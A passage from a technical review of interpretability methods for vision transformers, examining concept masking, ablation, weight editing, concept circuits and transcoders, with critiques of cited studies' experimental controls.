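The global concepts seem dispensable for classification, but in the last model the local ones do too. Each version got a new probe, so these figures measure what a probe can learn from the remaining information, not which concepts the original probe relied on. The local group is also at least twice as large as the global group in every model, so removing it takes away more. Removing it did far more damage in segmentation, where the B/16 model's score fell from 25.9 to 11.7.

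A concept can fire in a stable location even when its cause is elsewhere in the image. An Elsewhere concept would probably stay on the same lawn patches when the crop shifts slightly, so it would get a low score and count as local, even though the rabbit makes it fire. Masking and shifting the image therefore measure different things, and a concept can look local on one test but not the other.

### Editing a concept and drawing the result

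Masking goes from the image to the code. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, went the other way, changing a concept's code and using a decoder to turn the edited tokens back into a picture. For a patch token h, a concept with code z and atom d, the edited token is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z d

Setting γ to 0 removes the concept, and values above 1 strengthen it. Adding the change to the original token, instead of rebuilding the token from its codes, keeps the reconstruction error out of the comparison.

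Strengthening a concept and decoding the resulting picture helps interpret concepts that have nearly identical heat maps. One bird concept was active on pale tail feathers, but the images that activated it most left open whether it encoded colour, pose or flight. Strengthening it made the tail whiter in the decoded picture.

Gu and colleagues tested whether such edited pictures help an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, predict which of two similar images activates a concept more, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For DINOv3 concepts on a bird dataset, accuracy was 66.3% with only the images that activated the concept most, 73.0% with low-activation images added, and 74.8% with the edited pictures added as well. On ImageNet, adding the edited pictures to the other two sets of images lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%.

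Gu and colleagues also report an Elsewhere concept in DINOv3, which ranked first among the patch concepts influencing one class-token concept. This single example suggests that Elsewhere concepts aren't peculiar to DINOv2 or to one dictionary. Their prediction benchmark provides no further evidence, because it excludes concepts with over 20% of their activity on the background. Edits to patch concepts were also imprecise, and the target concept responded in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

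### Exact contributions and missing parts

Since a linear probe's logit splits into concept contributions, it is tempting to add up those located in a region and read the total as that region's importance. Suppose a rabbit logit of 2.0 consists of 1.0 from a face concept on the rabbit, 0.8 from an Elsewhere concept on the lawn, and 0.2 from a grass concept, also on the lawn. If covering a region removes whatever its pixels produced, the results are:

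| Region covered | Contributions located there | Actual drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Lawn | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The split is accurate for the codes but not for the image, because the lawn's tokens contain evidence that came from the rabbit.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested for this problem in real classifiers. Their own model divides an object into parts and encodes each part using only that part's patches. It adds separate terms for pairs of parts, and the logit is the exact sum of all the terms. They note that "exactness alone would hold for any linear head", so they also removed each part from the image and compared the effect with the contribution assigned to that part. On 200 test images of birds, the rank correlation between effect and assigned contribution was 0.94 for their model and no higher than 0.34 for any of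 the six competing classifiers.

The competitors differ from the new model in many ways, but Tomczyk and colleagues also compared versions of their own model. A version with a frozen DINOv2 and ordinary attention reached a correlation of 0.53. Encoding each part in isolation raised this to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Fine-tuning the full model with ordinary attention instead reduced the correlation to 0.31, although the contributions still summed exactly to the logit. After they replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, the fine-tuned version still assigned the part 86% of its original evidence.

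The isolated model has a built-in advantage on this test, because covering one part can't change the individual terms of the others. Because of this difference, the comparison shows that the mismatch comes from attention before the classifier, which a linear probe on DINOv2 can't undo. To predict the effect of covering the rabbit, researchers have to run the covered image through the network and compute new codes.

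### What a covered image does to a network

All these removal tests give the network images unlike its training images. A code may fall because the masked pixels mattered, or because the masked image is unfamiliar. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes how researchers have dealt with this. The ROAR test retrains the model on altered inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Work on a later test, ROAD, found that the shape of the mask can itself reveal the class. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated content instead of retraining the model.

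The choice of filling can change the results substantially. When Tomczyk and colleagues tested PDiscoFormer, one of the competing bird classifiers, 43% of a part's claimed evidence changed when they removed the other parts and filled the gaps with the average colour or noise, but 21% changed when they used blur. For their own model, about 6% of the evidence remained after they removed the part itself and used the average colour or noise, while 19% remained with blur, perhaps because a blurred wing still looks a little like a wing.

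RISE is partly protected from this problem. The averages for all regions come from images with similar amounts of masking, so the general strangeness of masked images can't explain why the rabbit stands out, though it could change the size of the effect. A mask cut exactly around the rabbit would be a worse test, because the silhouette alone might keep the Elsewhere concept active.

As a control, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev compared removing selected events from their representation of a video with removing the same number of random events. Removing the selected events changed the detectors' scores far more, although both removals disturbed the input features by about the same amount. A similar control for an Elsewhere concept would be to cover the rabbit in one copy of a picture and an equal area of lawn in another. Using a photograph of the same lawn without the rabbit would avoid masks.

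## Switching concepts off: ablation experiments on classifiers

Covering a rabbit in a picture changes hundreds of codes at once. An ablation experiment leaves the picture alone and changes only the codes that the researcher picks, partway through the network's computation:

1. Run an image through the network up to some layer and take the activations there.
2. Compute the codes with a sparse autoencoder.
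3. Set the chosen codes to zero.
4. Decode what remains and put it in place of the original activations.
5. Run the rest of the network and record the prediction.

Repeating this over a test set shows how much accuracy depends on the chosen concepts.

There are two ways to do step 4. Let m be a list with a 0 for each removed concept and a 1 for every other, and let b be the constant vector that many autoencoders add when decoding. The replacement is either

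a′ = (m ⊙ z)D + b

or

a′ = a − Σ_removed z_i d_i

The first version discards the reconstruction error. The second, which Gu and colleagues also used, keeps it, so when nothing is removed, the result is exactly the original activation.

For a linear probe on the last layer, step 5 is unnecessary, because the logit drops by the code times the alignment. This formula doesn't hold one layer earlier, because the tokens still pass through another attention layer and MLP, where the effect of one concept depends on the others. Suppose a unit in the MLP computes max(0, ears + whiskers − 1) and both codes are 1, so its output is 1. Removing either the ears or the whiskers lowers the output to 0. The two effects therefore add up to 2, although the output was only 1. Ears have no fixed alignment with the output, since removing them would have no effect if the whiskers were already missing.

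### Removing concepts from CLIP

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on a base-size CLIP model in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. Their autoencoder, PatchSAE, has 49,152 concepts and works on the output of layer 11 of 12, where each image has 196 patch tokens and a class token. On average, about 149 concepts are active per token, compared with eight in the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues. The classifier is CLIP with written class descriptions, averaged over 80 sentence templates.

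| What layer 12 receives | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original activations | 68.25% |
| Reconstruction from all concepts | 64.82% |
| Reconstruction with every code at zero | 0.1% |

The result in the last row follows from the experiment's design. With every code at zero, every token in every image becomes the same constant b, so CLIP gives every image the same answer. The ImageNet test images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, so that answer is right for 0.1% of them.

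The middle row conflicts with a footnote in the paper, where Lim and colleagues say they add a "reconstruction score" when they replace the activations, following earlier work on language models that puts the reconstruction error back. If they had added the error back here, keeping all the concepts would have restored the original activations and the full 68.25%. The 0.1% also suggests that they left the error out, because errors differ between images and would probably have given the classifier some information to use. The safest reading is that the ablations start from 64.82%, and that the missing 3.4 points reflect what the dictionary fails to capture.

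Lim and colleagues then removed concepts class by class. For each class, they ranked concepts by the number of tokens in the class's training images on which the concept's code exceeded 0.2. Removing a class's top concepts greatly reduced accuracy, and removing more reduced it further. Removing the same number of random concepts, or of concepts common across the whole dataset, made little difference until the number became large.

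The ranking uses only how often a concept's code exceeds the threshold, ignoring both how far it exceeds it and the class weights. A faint sky concept that covers 150 patches of every airliner picture would rank far above a strong "airliner" concept that is active only on the class token, even though CLIP's image vector comes from that token. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier depends on some of the concepts most common in a class, but not which ones, or whether the most common concept matters most.

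The random control is also weak, because only 0.3% of the concepts are active on a typical token. Removing 100 random concepts removes an active code from fewer than one token in three, and removing 1,000 removes only about three active codes per token. Most of the control ablations therefore change almost nothing, and would look harmless whether or not the classifier used concepts evenly. Concepts common across the dataset make a better comparison because removing them does change the activations. But their codes are similar on images of every class, so they were unlikely to separate the classes. A stricter control would remove concepts that are equally active on the same images and have equally large codes, but that rank low for the class in question.

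### When the mask depends on the answer

Each class has its own list of top concepts, so Lim and colleagues must choose a list for each test image. They don't explain how, but presumably an image of a cat gets the cat list. If so, they use the image's correct label to decide which concepts to remove.

This matters most in the reverse experiment, which keeps a class's top concepts and removes everything else. If a photograph labelled "cat" also shows a dog, keeping only the cat concepts removes the dog and makes the photograph easier to classify.

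Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, repeated the reverse experiment on the same kind of CLIP model with several autoencoders, including their own, which adjusts the number of active concepts to each input. Some of their accuracy figures, in percent, are:

| Dataset and autoencoder | 1 concept kept | 5 | 10 | 50 | All 49,152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
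| ImageNet, standard | 3.12 | 15.83 | 22.17 | 34.87 | 63.67 |
| ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' own | 10.93 | 33.47 | 42.13 | 59.95 | 65.09 |
| Food101 (dishes), fixed at 24 concepts per token | 0.99 | 24.42 | 42.88 | 66.80 | 47.67 |

On ImageNet, 50 concepts per class recover most of the full accuracy with one autoencoder and about half of it with the other. The choice of dictionary therefore strongly affects how concentrated the class information appears.

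In the Food101 row, restoring the other 49,102 concepts lowers accuracy by 19 points. Wang and colleagues saw similar declines on several datasets. On satellite images and textures, keeping only 10 or 50 concepts gave higher accuracy than the original CLIP. They attribute the declines to denoising, in which the top concepts carry the clear patterns and the rest interfere. But if the masks come from the correct labels, the same result would appear without any denoising, because the masks remove evidence for the wrong classes.

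Using one mask for all images would remove this problem. A researcher could delete the top 50 cat concepts from every test image and measure the accuracy for each class. If accuracy fell sharply for cats but held up for dogs, the concepts would be specific to cats. If it fell sharply for both, the concepts would be more general, such as fur. A researcher can't distinguish these cases with masks that change with the label, because those masks don't remove the cat concepts from dog images.

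### Same concepts, different classes

Lim and colleagues built PatchSAE mainly to study adaptation. They compared CLIP with MaPLe, which adapts CLIP to a new dataset by adding learned tokens to the early layers of its image and text encoders while keeping the original weights frozen. MaPLe trains on a few examples from half of a dataset's classes, called the base classes, and the other half are the novel classes.

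Adaptation could help in two ways. The image encoder might start to activate concepts that it previously missed, or the same concepts might come to count towards different classes. To tell these apart, Lim and colleagues listed each class's most frequently active concepts before and after adaptation and counted how many stayed high, dropped out or newly appeared. Roughly, a new concept had to go from outside the top 100 to inside the top 50. Four of their 11 datasets show the range of results on base classes:

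| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Concepts high in both | Dropped out | Newly active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 56.32% | 88.07% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 21.72% | 31.19% | 10.10 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.12% | 75.17% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 42.61% | 73.07% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

(The concept counts are averages per class. The paper's appendix also gives the two EuroSAT accuracies as those of a single class, which is probably a slip.)

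On Flowers102, adaptation eliminated 73% of the errors while the lists of top concepts hardly changed. In their ICLR 2025 slides, Lim and colleagues report that for one flower, the king protea, concept activity before and after adaptation had a correlation of 0.99. When they kept only the same few top concepts in both models, the adapted model named the flower correctly and the original didn't. If the codes are the same and the answers differ, something after the codes must have changed. The obvious candidate is the text encoder, whose learned tokens change the class vectors. In the reliance score, W changed while Z stayed about the same.

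EuroSAT is the exception. Its satellite images look unlike CLIP's usual images, and about four new concepts per class became prominent after adaptation. For the herbaceous vegetation class, the correlation was 0.82. Lim and colleagues say adaptation may have improved perception in this case, but they leave the question open.

The results on the novel classes of Flowers102 also fit the remapping account. Their top concepts were just as stable, but accuracy fell from 69.26% to 68.41%. A better image encoder would probably have improved accuracy on these unfamiliar flowers too, whereas a mapping tuned to the base classes would not necessarily do so.

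These results don't rule out changes in the image encoder. The comparison counts how often a code exceeds a threshold, so a concept whose code triples on the same patches counts as unchanged. It also covers only the most common concepts, but a rare one can separate two similar flowers. In addition, PatchSAE learned its atoms from unadapted CLIP. If adaptation creates a new direction for "king protea", PatchSAE has no atom for it, and the new information ends up in the reconstruction error. Lim and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on an adapted model and got consistent masking results, but that model was adapted to ImageNet, not to flowers.

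Researchers could test this directly by combining the original image encoder with the adapted class vectors, and the adapted image encoder with the original class vectors. If the first combination reached nearly 88% on Flowers102, the change in mapping would explain the gain. A poor result would be hard to interpret, because MaPLe trains its two sets of tokens together. Lim and colleagues ran a similar experiment, varying which model chose the top concepts and which did the classifying, but they swapped only the mask. The codes still came from the classifying model. Researchers could also build a dictionary for CLIP's final image vector, where the alignments with the class vectors are exact, and see which alignments adaptation changed.

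### Editing single concepts in patches

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) changed one concept at a time and added the reconstruction error back, as in the second formula above. Without an edit, this procedure does not change the output, so any change in the prediction comes from the edit.

Their bird classifier is a linear probe on CLIP's final class token, with 79.9% accuracy on 200 species. They edit the patch tokens at layer 11, so the edits can affect the class token only through the last layer's attention. Suppressing a "blue feathers" concept in a picture of a blue jay changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, suppressing the black necklace changed it from Canada warbler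 to Wilson's warbler, and suppressing red feathers changed it from purple finch to field sparrow.

These edits are more informative than a drop in accuracy. Random damage to an activation would also make a classifier fail, but the classifier would be unlikely to predict the species that differs only in the suppressed trait.

The team repeated this for segmentation, using a linear head on DINOv2 with a modest overlap score of 35.1 out of 100. After they suppressed a "sand" concept in all patches, the head relabelled the beach as earth and water and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. In another image, suppressing a "car" concept also removed a van, so the concept was either broader than its label or too similar to the van concept.

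The evidence is single images that people found by exploring an interactive tool. Stevens and colleagues give no accuracy over a test set after editing and no comparison with random concepts. The tool also lets users raise or lower a concept's code, and lowering it below zero does more than remove the concept. In a systematic test, researchers would fix the size of the edit and record the expected species in advance. They would then suppress the blue-feather concept in every blue jay picture and count how many predictions changed to the nutcracker.

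Putting the error back can make an ablation understate a concept's effect, because both this autoencoder and PatchSAE use the older training penalty, which shrinks codes. Suppose a patch contains 1.0 units of blue and the autoencoder gives it a code of 0.8. The other 0.2 units are in the reconstruction error, so zeroing the code and then restoring the error leaves a fifth of the blue in place.

### Editing the classifier's weights

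*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) changes the final classifier rather than the codes. The experiments use a base-size vision transformer and a convolutional network, ResNet-18, both fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For the transformer, the autoencoder encodes the class token after the last layer. Its codes can be negative, unlike those in the other dictionaries. A class's dominant concept is the one whose code, averaged over the class's images, has the largest absolute value.

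To suppress a concept whose atom has the entries c_1, c_2 and so on, Flovik shrinks every classifier weight according to the size of the matching entry:

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

where i is the class, j the coordinate and α the strength of the edit. On the transformer, suppressing the dominant "church" concept brought accuracy on churches down to nearly zero and left the other nine classes largely unaffected. Here the same edit applies to every test image, so the method passes the specificity check that label-dependent masks can't provide.

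But shrinking these weights isn't the same as removing the concept. With the three atoms from the earlier example (ears, snow and daylight) and the rabbit weights (2, −1), an image with 0.5 units of ears, 0.2 of snow and no daylight has the activation (0.5, 0.2) and a rabbit logit of 0.8. Suppressing daylight, whose atom is (0.6, 0.8), with α = 1 changes the weights to (0.8, −0.2). The logit falls to 0.36, although the image contains no daylight. Zeroing the daylight code would have left it at 0.8. A large effect in this design can therefore come from other concepts that share coordinates with the target. With only ten well-separated classes, these side effects may not show up in accuracy.

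Flovik also computes how strong an edit each class can withstand. The critical threshold, α_crit, is the edit strength at which an image's logit for its own class reaches zero, ignoring the class constant. Computing it requires only the image's activation, the atom and the weights. Flovik compared α_crit with the edit strength at which accuracy on the class fell to 50%. The two agreed well for ResNet-18 but were further apart for the transformer, whose predictions flipped well before the logit reached zero.

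Flovik suggests that the transformer's curved representation space and less confident outputs may be responsible. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that α_crit doesn't account for the other classes. If the church class has a logit of 5 and the runner-up has a logit of 4, the prediction changes long before the church logit reaches zero. A threshold based on the gap between the two logits would be a fairer predictor and would require no extra experiments.

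### Activations the network never sees

Zeroing codes raises the same problem as masking images, because it can produce activations that no photograph would. Later layers may then respond to these unusual activations as well as to the missing concept.

Before a layer uses a token, it rescales the token to a roughly standard length. Suppose a token consists of two perpendicular concepts with codes of 3 and 4. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives amounts of 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher zeroes the code of 4, the other concept becomes the whole token, and its amount after rescaling rises from 0.6 to 1. The measured effect therefore combines the removal of one concept with a two-thirds increase in the other.

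Keeping only a few concepts changes a token far more than removing a few. A PatchSAE token normally has about 149 active concepts, and a token with only one is unlike anything CLIP processed in training. The 3% accuracy with one concept in Wang and colleagues' test may therefore reflect how layer 12 handles such tokens as much as the information in the concept. The results from removing ten concepts are more trustworthy.

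Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing a code with its dataset average, or with the code from a randomly chosen image, instead of with zero. They can also make a control edit of the same size in an unrelated direction and compare the damage.

### Concepts that stand in for each other

Redundant concepts can hide each other's effect inside the network, just as ears and whiskers did in the probe. Suppose a unit computes min(1, ears + whiskers) and both codes are 1. Removing either concept alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

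*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a convolutional network trained to recognise aircraft. Blurring the image regions where selected concepts were active reduced the evidence for the predicted class more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the concepts themselves had much smaller effects and changed none of the final predictions. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, because blurring an engine removes its shape, texture and outline together, while suppressing one concept leaves the others to support the same answer. A classifier may therefore need a region of the image without needing any particular concept active there.

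Flovik found a similar contrast between classes in ResNet-18. A "tower" concept was active on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected accuracy on churches, which Flovik attributes to other church evidence such as stained glass and steeples. The concept was therefore often active on churches without being necessary for classifying them, so a ranking by frequency would place it too high for that class.

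The amount of redundancy depends on training as well as on the images. When Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 in batches of 8 to 16 images, suppressing one dominant concept could bring any class close to zero accuracy. With batches of 64 to 128, this worked for only some of the classes. One hypothesis is that the larger batches produced more entangled concepts.

Testing pairs exposes redundancy. For two concepts A and B, the interaction is

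I = drop(A and B) − drop(A) − drop(B)

It is 1 for the unit above, and a positive value means that each concept can compensate for the loss of the other. For the earlier unit, which needed both ears and whiskers, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A token with 149 active concepts has 11,026 pairs, and larger groups can be redundant even when no pair is. Researchers can't test every combination, but they can remove whole groups of concepts that are similar or usually occur together.

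### Comparing scores with ablations

None of these studies compares reliance scores with ablation effects on the same vision transformer. Lim and colleagues chose concepts by frequency, Stevens and colleagues by eye, and Flovik by average code. Flovik's comparison of α_crit with measured accuracy comes closest, but it tests a threshold for one concept per class instead of a ranking of many concepts.

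The comparison would be easy to run on DINOv2 with an existing dictionary. At the last layer, the change in each logit can be calculated in advance, so the useful measurement is how many predictions change. Researchers could pick some concepts that are common in a class but barely aligned with its weights, and others that are rarer but strongly aligned, then remove equal numbers of each from all test images. If removing the common concepts changed as many predictions as removing the aligned ones, the score would be a poor guide to which concepts the predictions depend on.

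Repeating this at layer 11 would be a stronger test, because the effect of removing a concept there could differ from what its alignment predicts. The alignment can only be estimated at that layer, for example as the average slope of the logit as the code changes, and the network's last layer could change the actual effect.

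## Tracing concepts through the layers before the classifier

A reliance score covers only the concepts that the classifier takes as input. A concept in an earlier layer gets no credit if its whole effect is to produce one of them. Suppose that "ears" and "rabbit" are perpendicular directions, and that the probe's rabbit weights are 0 for ears and 2 for rabbit. In a middle layer, a picture has an ear code of 1.5 and no rabbit code yet. A later MLP then adds

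rabbit = 2 · max(0, ears − 0.5) = 2

and leaves the ear code as it was. The rabbit logit is 2 × 2 = 4. At the last layer the rabbit concept scores 4 and ears score 1.5 × 0 = 0.

That zero is correct for the last layer, where removing ears changes nothing. Removing ears in the middle layer, however, stops the rabbit concept from appearing and lowers the logit from 4 to 0. The classifier relies on ears indirectly. (Adding the two effects would count the same evidence twice, since the 4 points that depend on ears are the 4 points that the rabbit concept contributes.)

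### Building a concept circuit

A concept circuit is a graph of such dependencies. Its nodes are concepts at several layers, and its links show which concepts influence which. Researchers typically build one as follows:

1. Learn a dictionary for each layer, run an image through the network and record the codes.
2. Estimate the influence of each source concept s on each later target concept t as a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s, the source's code times the slope of the target's code.
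3. Prune the weak links and the concepts that hardly affect the logit.
4. Test the remaining graph by intervening on the network.

Step 2 applies the gradient × input method to a later concept instead of the logit. This takes much less computation than removing every concept in turn, but the slope describes only small changes. In the example, the slope is 2, so the estimated influence of ears is 1.5 × 2 = 3, but removing them lowers the rabbit code by only 2. The estimate can also be too low. If the MLP computed min(1, ears), the slope at 1.5 would be zero, and step 3 would prune a link that matters.

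Images also produce very large graphs. With 196 patches, two concepts in different layers can have up to 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs of positions. Researchers therefore combine each concept's activity across tokens into one node. This makes the graph readable but removes the locations, so it could show that a rabbit-face concept feeds an Elsewhere concept, but not that the information travels from the rabbit to the lawn.

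### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, researchers keep its concepts and replace the code of every other concept with a typical value, such as its mean. Faithfulness then has a more specific meaning than it does for scores:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

m is usually the class logit, G is the full graph and ∅ is the empty graph. Completeness is the faithfulness of what remains after removing the circuit, so lower is better. If the logit is 10 with all concepts, 2 with none, 8 with only the circuit and 4 with everything except the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.25.

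Faithfulness and completeness detect different failures. If either ears or whiskers are enough to produce the rabbit concept, a circuit that contains only the ears can be perfectly faithful. Its completeness score will be close to 1 because the whiskers can still produce the concept when the circuit is removed, and a score that high means the circuit is missing something. Neither measure tests the links inside the circuit, since both are computed only from the output.

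### The residual replacement model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three base-size networks: DINOv2, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They select the k concepts in the last layer that most influence the class logit, then the k concepts in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and continue back to the first layer. On 1,500 ImageNet images, faithfulness was:

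| Circuit | Supervised model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected concepts, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected concepts, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The correction removes or rescales gradient paths through parts of the network that make gradients noisy, such as attention and normalisation. It adds 20 to 30 points, so multiplying a concept's code by the ordinary gradient is a fairly poor way to estimate the concept's influence in these networks.

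Each percentage summarises circuits of many sizes, from no concepts to all of them, so the 94.1% doesn't apply to the circuits that people can read, which have about three concepts per layer.

Kim and colleagues also tested the links in a circuit by removing its concepts in one layer and measuring how far the codes of its later concepts fell. The average drop was 54% to 55%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. An older method, designed to find concepts that affect the next layers, produced slightly larger drops (55% to 57%), but its faithfulness was only 37% to 56%. A circuit can therefore contain real links and still miss much of what determines the logit.

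In one example, the supervised model recognises a Granny Smith apple. Layers 0 to 5 mostly contain concepts for green, a concept for round shapes appears in layer 6, and one for round fruit appears by layer 8. A concept specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and dominates the decision from there on. Scoring concepts only at the last layer would attribute the decision to this concept without showing that the concept depends on green.

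The most interesting step in this example is between layers 8 and 9, where colour and shape supposedly combine into a new concept. The reconstruction error seems to have contributed substantially to that concept, so the named concepts explain only part of the step.

Circuits can also reveal shortcuts. ImageNet pictures of freight cars often include graffiti, and in the supervised model, graffiti, container and wheel concepts all fed a "freight car" concept one layer later. Kim and colleagues took seven classes with known shortcuts, picked one shortcut concept for each from the circuit of a single image, and removed it. The model then got better at separating pictures of the class from pictures that contained only the shortcut. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

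This test gives better evidence of reliance than a faithfulness score because it includes pictures where the shortcut appears without the class. But the people who chose the concepts already knew which shortcuts to look for. Removing the wheel concept instead of the graffiti concept would be a useful control.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a token contains at one layer. It doesn't describe how the network computed it, so the influence of one concept on another still has to pass through the original MLPs. A transcoder, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains for language models, imitates the MLP itself:

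- sparse autoencoder: activation → codes → the same activation
- transcoder: MLP input → codes → MLP output

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version to study language models. Its concepts receive input at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} z_k D_{k→l}

where z_k holds the codes from layer k and D_{k→l} holds the directions that they write at layer l. For a given input, Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. The direct influence of one concept on another (before the threshold that decides whether the target becomes active) is then linear, so code times slope is exact.

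But it is exact only for the replacement network, and Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original network may use different mechanisms. Holding attention fixed also leaves unexplained why the network moved information between tokens, which is much of what researchers would want to know about an Elsewhere concept.

A replacement should at least classify as well as the original. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tested this on CLIP with 100 ImageNet classes:

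| What the cross-layer transcoder replaces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.42% |
| All 12 MLPs, class token only | 80.86% |
| Last five MLPs, all tokens | 80.44% |
| All 12 MLPs, all tokens | 68.90% |

The class-token result is less impressive than it looks because the patch tokens still go through the original MLPs. Replacing everything lowers accuracy by 11.5 points because small errors build up from layer to layer. Single-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer ones, with 70.10%, so the argument for cross-layer transcoders has to be that their circuits are simpler.

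*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that replacing all 12 MLPs in CLIP with single-layer transcoders lowered accuracy on a narrower set of icon images only from 74.3% to 72.9%. But the modified model gave a different answer from the original on 9.8% of the images.

### Transcoder and autoencoder circuits compared

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, built circuits for CLIP, the first-generation DINO and a supervised vision transformer. They compared cross-layer transcoders with sparse autoencoders of the same dictionary size and sparsity on 50 random ImageNet classes. The transcoder circuits were more faithful and more complete for all three networks at every circuit size. On CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4% for faithfulness and 22.1% for completeness.

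Some of this advantage may come from the gradients. Chen and colleagues describe ordinary attribution patching, which multiplies each code by its gradient. Kim and colleagues gained 30 points on CLIP by correcting the gradients while keeping the same autoencoders. The two tests differ too much to compare their numbers directly, but autoencoder circuits with corrected gradients would be a fairer baseline. The interventions may also be unequal, because the transcoder replaces only the MLPs, so attention can still carry information that belongs to no concept in the graph.

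Chen and colleagues also computed a global circuit, which doesn't depend on any single image. Each link is the alignment between what the source concept writes and what the target concept responds to, multiplied by how often the two are active together. This resembles the reliance score, with a weight fixed by training and a frequency measured on images. To test it, they replaced the ten most important upstream concepts for each class with their average values and measured accuracy on the 50 classes:

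| Concepts replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top 10 by alignment alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top 10 by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top 10 by the product | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The product identified more important concepts than either factor alone in all three networks, which supports combining them. But the differences for DINO are small, and replacing random concepts raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so gaps of a few points may not mean much.

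Another experiment used a linear probe on CLIP that tells waterbirds from landbirds. In the training pictures, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, so the probe can use the background as a shortcut. Chen and colleagues built one circuit from pictures with water and one from pictures with land, then replaced the concepts that appeared in only one circuit. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 0.48 to 0.71. The same procedure with an ordinary sparse autoencoder raised it to 0.53, and replacing randomly chosen, highly active concepts lowered it to 0.22.

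Accuracy for landbirds on land fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.95, but the same pattern of changes would appear if the probe had simply become more likely to output "waterbird". Results for landbirds on water would help to distinguish this explanation from reduced reliance on the background, which should improve accuracy on those images too.

### How a transcoder can skip a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the method on a small network whose algorithm is known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer checks whether both are true.

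The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without activating any concept in the second layer. Its first-layer concepts acted as a lookup table and produced the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the real network, so the real network needs the intermediate step that the transcoder's circuit leaves out.

Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty increases with each active concept, but only slightly when an already active concept writes to more layers. In an image classifier, a real chain from ears to head to rabbit could therefore appear as two separate links, one from ears to head and one from ears to rabbit. The circuit would correctly show that the classifier depends on ears, but wrongly suggest that the head concept plays no part in producing the rabbit concept.

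Chen and colleagues train with the same kind of penalty, so their circuits may have this problem. So far, the evidence outside the toy network comes from language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active concepts as later layers, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way did not show this imbalance.

The same bias could affect how researchers interpret results from vision models. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that concepts from many layers contribute to CLIP's final class token. They take this to mean that the class token gathers information across the network. The transcoder might account for some of that spread, but it can't account for all of it, because the patch tokens in the same transcoder depended mostly on concepts from their own layer.

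### Circuits without concepts

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from the network's own components, without dictionaries. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and the links are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Such a circuit shows which connections the network needs to recognise a zebra, but not whether they carry information about stripes, legs or something else.

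For each class, they take 128 correctly classified images and make a copy of each with the object removed and the gap filled in. They then go through the connections one at a time, replacing the original image's signal with the copy's. If this changes the class logit by less than a threshold, they prune the connection.

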